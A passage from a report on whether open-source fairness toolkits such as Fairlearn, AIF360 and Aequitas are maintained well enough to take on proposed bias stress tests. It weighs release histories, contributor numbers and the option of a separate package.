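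The timing also weakens the incentive. As adopted in 2024, the Act would apply these duties to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A lender planning its compliance work needs to check which date is in force.

### Who would keep the code working

Fairness tools often fall out of maintenance. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) collected 62 open-source tools and found that, as of 2024, only 32% had any code changes in the past year. A companion study, *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025), reports that 53% of projects became inactive within three years. It also classed 32% as active, but the two studies cover nearly the same tools, so this does not independently confirm the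 first study's figure. Neither study compares fairness tools with other open-source software, which may be just as short-lived.

Projects from companies and other non-academic organisations were the most stable in the companion study. Active projects had on average about 14 more contributors than inactive ones, though a busy project also attracts contributors. Requests for enhancements, which would include adding a stress test, took longest to resolve in most of the active projects that labelled their issues.

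Fairlearn's maintainers publish a comparison of toolkits, which gave these latest releases in June 2026:

| Toolkit | Latest release | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness Indicators | 0.52.0 | June 2026 |
| Fairlearn | 0.14.0 | June 2026 |
| Aequitas | 1.1.0 | February 2026 |
| AIF360 | 0.6.1 | April 2024 |
| Seldonian Toolkit | Alpha version | September 2022 |
| What-If Tool | 1.8.1 | October 2021 |

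Of the two main toolkits, Fairlearn had six releases between July 2023 and June 2026 and AIF360 had two, according to the release dates in piwheels' *aif360*. Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* already has a page for version 0.15.0, which suggests that work is continuing, though that version may not have been released yet.

AIF360's repository was still open in September 2025 but had last been updated in December 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. An automated check in August 2025 found no new code or issue activity in the previous 90 days and scored the project zero out of ten for maintenance. It also found 426 known security vulnerabilities, most of them probably in the outside packages that AIF360 can use. A bank's security team might refuse to install AIF360 because of these vulnerabilities alone.

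AIF360 can still work despite its age, since its formulas haven't changed, but adding to it is harder. AIF360's contributor guide requires outsiders to submit new code as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer has to approve. In February 2025, RepositoryStats counted 56 open pull requests. Unless somebody takes over the project, a stress test submitted to AIF360 would probably be left waiting too.

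Fairlearn is the more realistic place to add the new routines, but its team looks small. The notes for version 0.12.0 in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of fairlearn* list three new contributors and two returning ones. Every new function would also add to the compatibility work that already dominates its releases.

### A separate package

Sharma and colleagues could avoid both queues by releasing their routines as a separate package. It could accept any model that follows scikit-learn's conventions and use Fairlearn for the metrics. They could change it quickly, and its failure would not burden Fairlearn's maintainers.

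Fairlearn's dashboard, an interactive display that let users compare models without reading code, is a precedent. Six of Deng and colleagues' 11 participants said it was useful, and some thought it would help them explain fairness problems to managers. Fairlearn later stopped developing the dashboard, and it moved to Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox. That project was well staffed and accepted 637 code changes in 2022, but Fairlearn users now have to find and install a second tool to use the dashboard.

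A stress-test package from a university would have no such staff. It would also inherit the toolkits' compatibility problems. AIF360's instructions cover Python 3.8 to 3.11, while Fairlearn now requires 3.11 or later, so a package that officially supported the current releases of both could support only Python 3.11. Leaving out AIF360 would remove that problem but exclude several of the algorithms that Sharma and colleagues tested.

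Aequitas may be a better place to add stress tests than AIF360 or Fairlearn. Its newer version, Aequitas Flow, is already built around experiments that compare methods, so the level of injected bias could become one more setting. Its release in February 2026 also suggests that someone is maintaining it.

The easiest first step would be to add a worked example to Fairlearn's user guide. It could use the loop above, with a warning to choose the bias and its range for the case at hand. An example needs far less upkeep than a new function, and Deng and colleagues' participants went straight to examples. If users copied it and asked for more, the maintainers would have evidence of demand before they agreed to maintain a new function.
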